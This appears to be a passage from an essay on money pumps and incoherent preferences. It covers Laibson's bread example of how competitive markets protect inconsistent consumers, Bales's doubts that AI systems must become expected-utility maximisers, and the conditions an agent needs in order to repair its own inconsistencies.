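Go has a winner and a loser, so an opponent always gains from a mistake. In a market, several people may want to exploit the same mistake, and their rivalry can protect the victim. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example that we can put in terms of bread. A man has three loaves for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. If he eats c₁, c₂ and c₃ loaves on the three days, he judges the plan today by

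ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃).

He gives the later days half weight but treats them equally. Tomorrow, however, he will judge what is left by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, giving the last day half the weight of the one before. He doesn't expect this change. The table shows his loaves for the three days if he deals with one trader or with several who compete:

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
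| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader offers terms just good enough for the man to accept. He sells the man bread for the last day, then buys some of it back, and keeps about a third of a loaf. Competing traders have to offer better terms until they make no profit. Under those terms, the man swaps half a loaf from tomorrow to the last day, and the next day swaps it back without losing any bread.

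Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that no sequence of trades in a competitive market strictly reduces what a consumer started with, whatever the consumer believes about their own future behaviour. The theorem assumes that preferences are separable over time, as in the example, where each day's bread adds its own amount to the total. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition that also rules out such losses.

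Competition therefore protects the man's bread, but it also lets his incoherence persist. If nobody can profit from his incoherence, exploitation gives him no reason to change and doesn't drive him out of the market. Exploitation pushes people more strongly toward consistency where one trader has power over the victim, or where few people know about the conflict.

The protection isn't complete. According to *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the work, money pumps become plausible again when trading has costs and people misjudge their own future behaviour. The man can also do badly without losing any bread. If he starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 loaves, competitive trading leads him to 3, 2 and 1, which is worse by the standards he has today, tomorrow and on the last day. No trader has made a profit, so no exploiter's gains could reveal the problem.

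Long contracts may reduce this harm. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) find that, for consumers with the same bias, the loss disappears as contracts get longer, because the distortion affects only the last period. In that case too, the market reduces the harm from the incoherence without removing the incoherence itself.

Firms may even have a reason not to teach their customers. In an example of Laibson's, with figures added here, a bank account costs $100 to provide. Half the customers fail to foresee $60 in fees, so competition pushes the price of opening an account down to $70. The uninformed customers pay $130 in total, while informed ones pay $70 and spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the fees. A rival that charged $100 with no hidden fees and explained the first bank's fees would gain nothing, because the customers it informed would stay where they were and pay the equivalent of $80. The customers'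 mistake is ignorance rather than incoherence, but a firm that profits from an incoherence could have the same reason not to correct it.

### How much does an AI gain from being unexploitable?

The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument that advanced AI systems must act as expected utility theory requires, because others would otherwise exploit them. He finds that an agent can violate one of the theory's conditions, continuity, without suffering a guaranteed loss. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of a disaster isn't worth paying a penny to avoid. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, even one in a trillion, violates this condition, but each penny does buy it a little safety.

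His more practical objection is that being unexploitable may not be worth the effort. To money-pump an AI, someone has to know its preferences and have something it wants to trade for. That person might not need a money pump, because fraud, threats and better information also work on coherent victims. Learning about financial markets might therefore protect an AI better than putting the same effort into making its preferences fully consistent. Exact expected utility calculations also become impossibly long when an agent distinguishes many possible situations.

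Bales points out that companies face fierce competition and still let their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. The example would be stronger if we knew how often real boards have circular preferences, because if they rarely do, competition may have had little to correct.

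He expects exploitation to make AI systems more consistent, mostly in situations they meet often or where the danger of exploitation is serious. Many untested conflicts would still remain. An opponent will exploit such a conflict only if they can find it, bring its parts together and keep enough of the profit to justify the search.

### What an agent needs to correct itself

An agent can correct its own incoherences without an opponent exploiting them first. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that systems that improve themselves will converge on the rational agent of economic theory. To do so, an agent must notice an incoherence, care about the resulting loss, be able to change, and judge the repair worthwhile.

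An agent can easily notice conflicts among its preferences if it can list them. A language model could compare all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, and an ordinary program could then find every circular preference. If the model's answers also varied between 20 kinds of document, it would need about 2.5 million comparisons, which is still possible. Conflicts are harder to find when they depend on situations that nobody has thought to list. More thinking doesn't always help, because an agent may check its judgements with the same faulty judgement. KataGo lost less often when it examined more positions, but it evaluated them with the same network that had misjudged the ring.

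An agent that notices a conflict may be unable to correct it. A language model can detect during a conversation that two of its answers disagree, but the conversation doesn't normally change its parameters, so it may repeat the conflict with the next user. To make the correction last, the model would need a lasting memory or retraining by its developers.

The coffee program could also block the loss without repairing the conflict, by adopting a rule never to finish a round of trades with the same number of tins and less money. The trader's scheme would then fail, but the program would still value tins differently in the two markets and would still make other mistakes, such as keeping its stock in the wrong place. People do something similar when they protect themselves by ignoring unsolicited offers.

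The last condition is cost. Suppose correcting the coffee program's prices costs $500, and the program is expected to trade one round across both markets twice a year. The conflict costs it $6 a year, so the repair would take more than 83 years to pay for itself. If a trader exploits the program for twenty rounds a day, the program loses $60 a day and the repair pays for itself in nine days. Exploitation can therefore make self-correction worthwhile, even where neither alone would remove the conflict.

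### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to reform?

The condition that the agent must care about the loss is arguably harder to meet than it seems. Suppose an agent considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2, and will buy or sell at either price. Someone sells it an apple for $2 and buys the apple back for $1. The agent is a dollar poorer, but it considered both trades fair. Those two valuations therefore imply that having $1 is as good as having $2, and they give the agent no reason to reform.

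The problem can spread to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, it is worth both one apple and two apples. A chain of fair trades may connect everything the agent values, and the agent would then be implicitly indifferent between all those things. Its evaluations conflict over whether to become more or less coherent, and the conflict itself doesn't determine which evaluation should win.

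This is a good objection to the idea that incoherence alone gives an agent a reason to become coherent. It is weaker against an agent that holds some preferences more firmly than others. Most people who discovered the apple trades would keep their preference for $2 over $1 and change what they would pay for an apple. One inconsistency also doesn't make people indifferent to everything, just as two conflicting beliefs don't make them believe everything. The agent needs a preference it holds firmly enough to use in deciding which of the others to change.

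The objection also doesn't affect selection or exploitation, because an agent that keeps losing money may go bankrupt whether or not it has a reason to mind the losses.

### Different repairs lead to different values

An agent that does decide to reform usually has several ways to do it. Reversing any one of the taxi traveller's three preferences breaks the circle:

| Preference the traveller reverses | Ranking after the repair |
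|---|---|
| San Francisco over Berkeley | Berkeley, San Jose, San Francisco |
| San Jose over San Francisco | San Francisco, Berkeley, San Jose |
| Berkeley over San Jose | San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley |

Each repair changes only one preference, and each leaves the traveller with a different favourite city. Someone who knew only that the traveller would become coherent couldn't predict which city it would favour.

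Bales notes that this can make an agent reluctant to correct its preferences. If the traveller reverses its preference for Berkeley over San Jose, it will later pay $50 to ride from Berkeley to San Jose, which it now considers a worse place. It may prefer an occasional loop to that permanent change.

The choice of repair matters to other people too. The coffee program could value a tin at $15 everywhere, or at $10, or at the $12 its developers use to score it. Any of these would end the trader's profits. But if the program values tins at $15 and they cost $13, it buys as many as it can, and its developers lose a dollar on each. No money pump will reveal this mistake, because the program values tins consistently.
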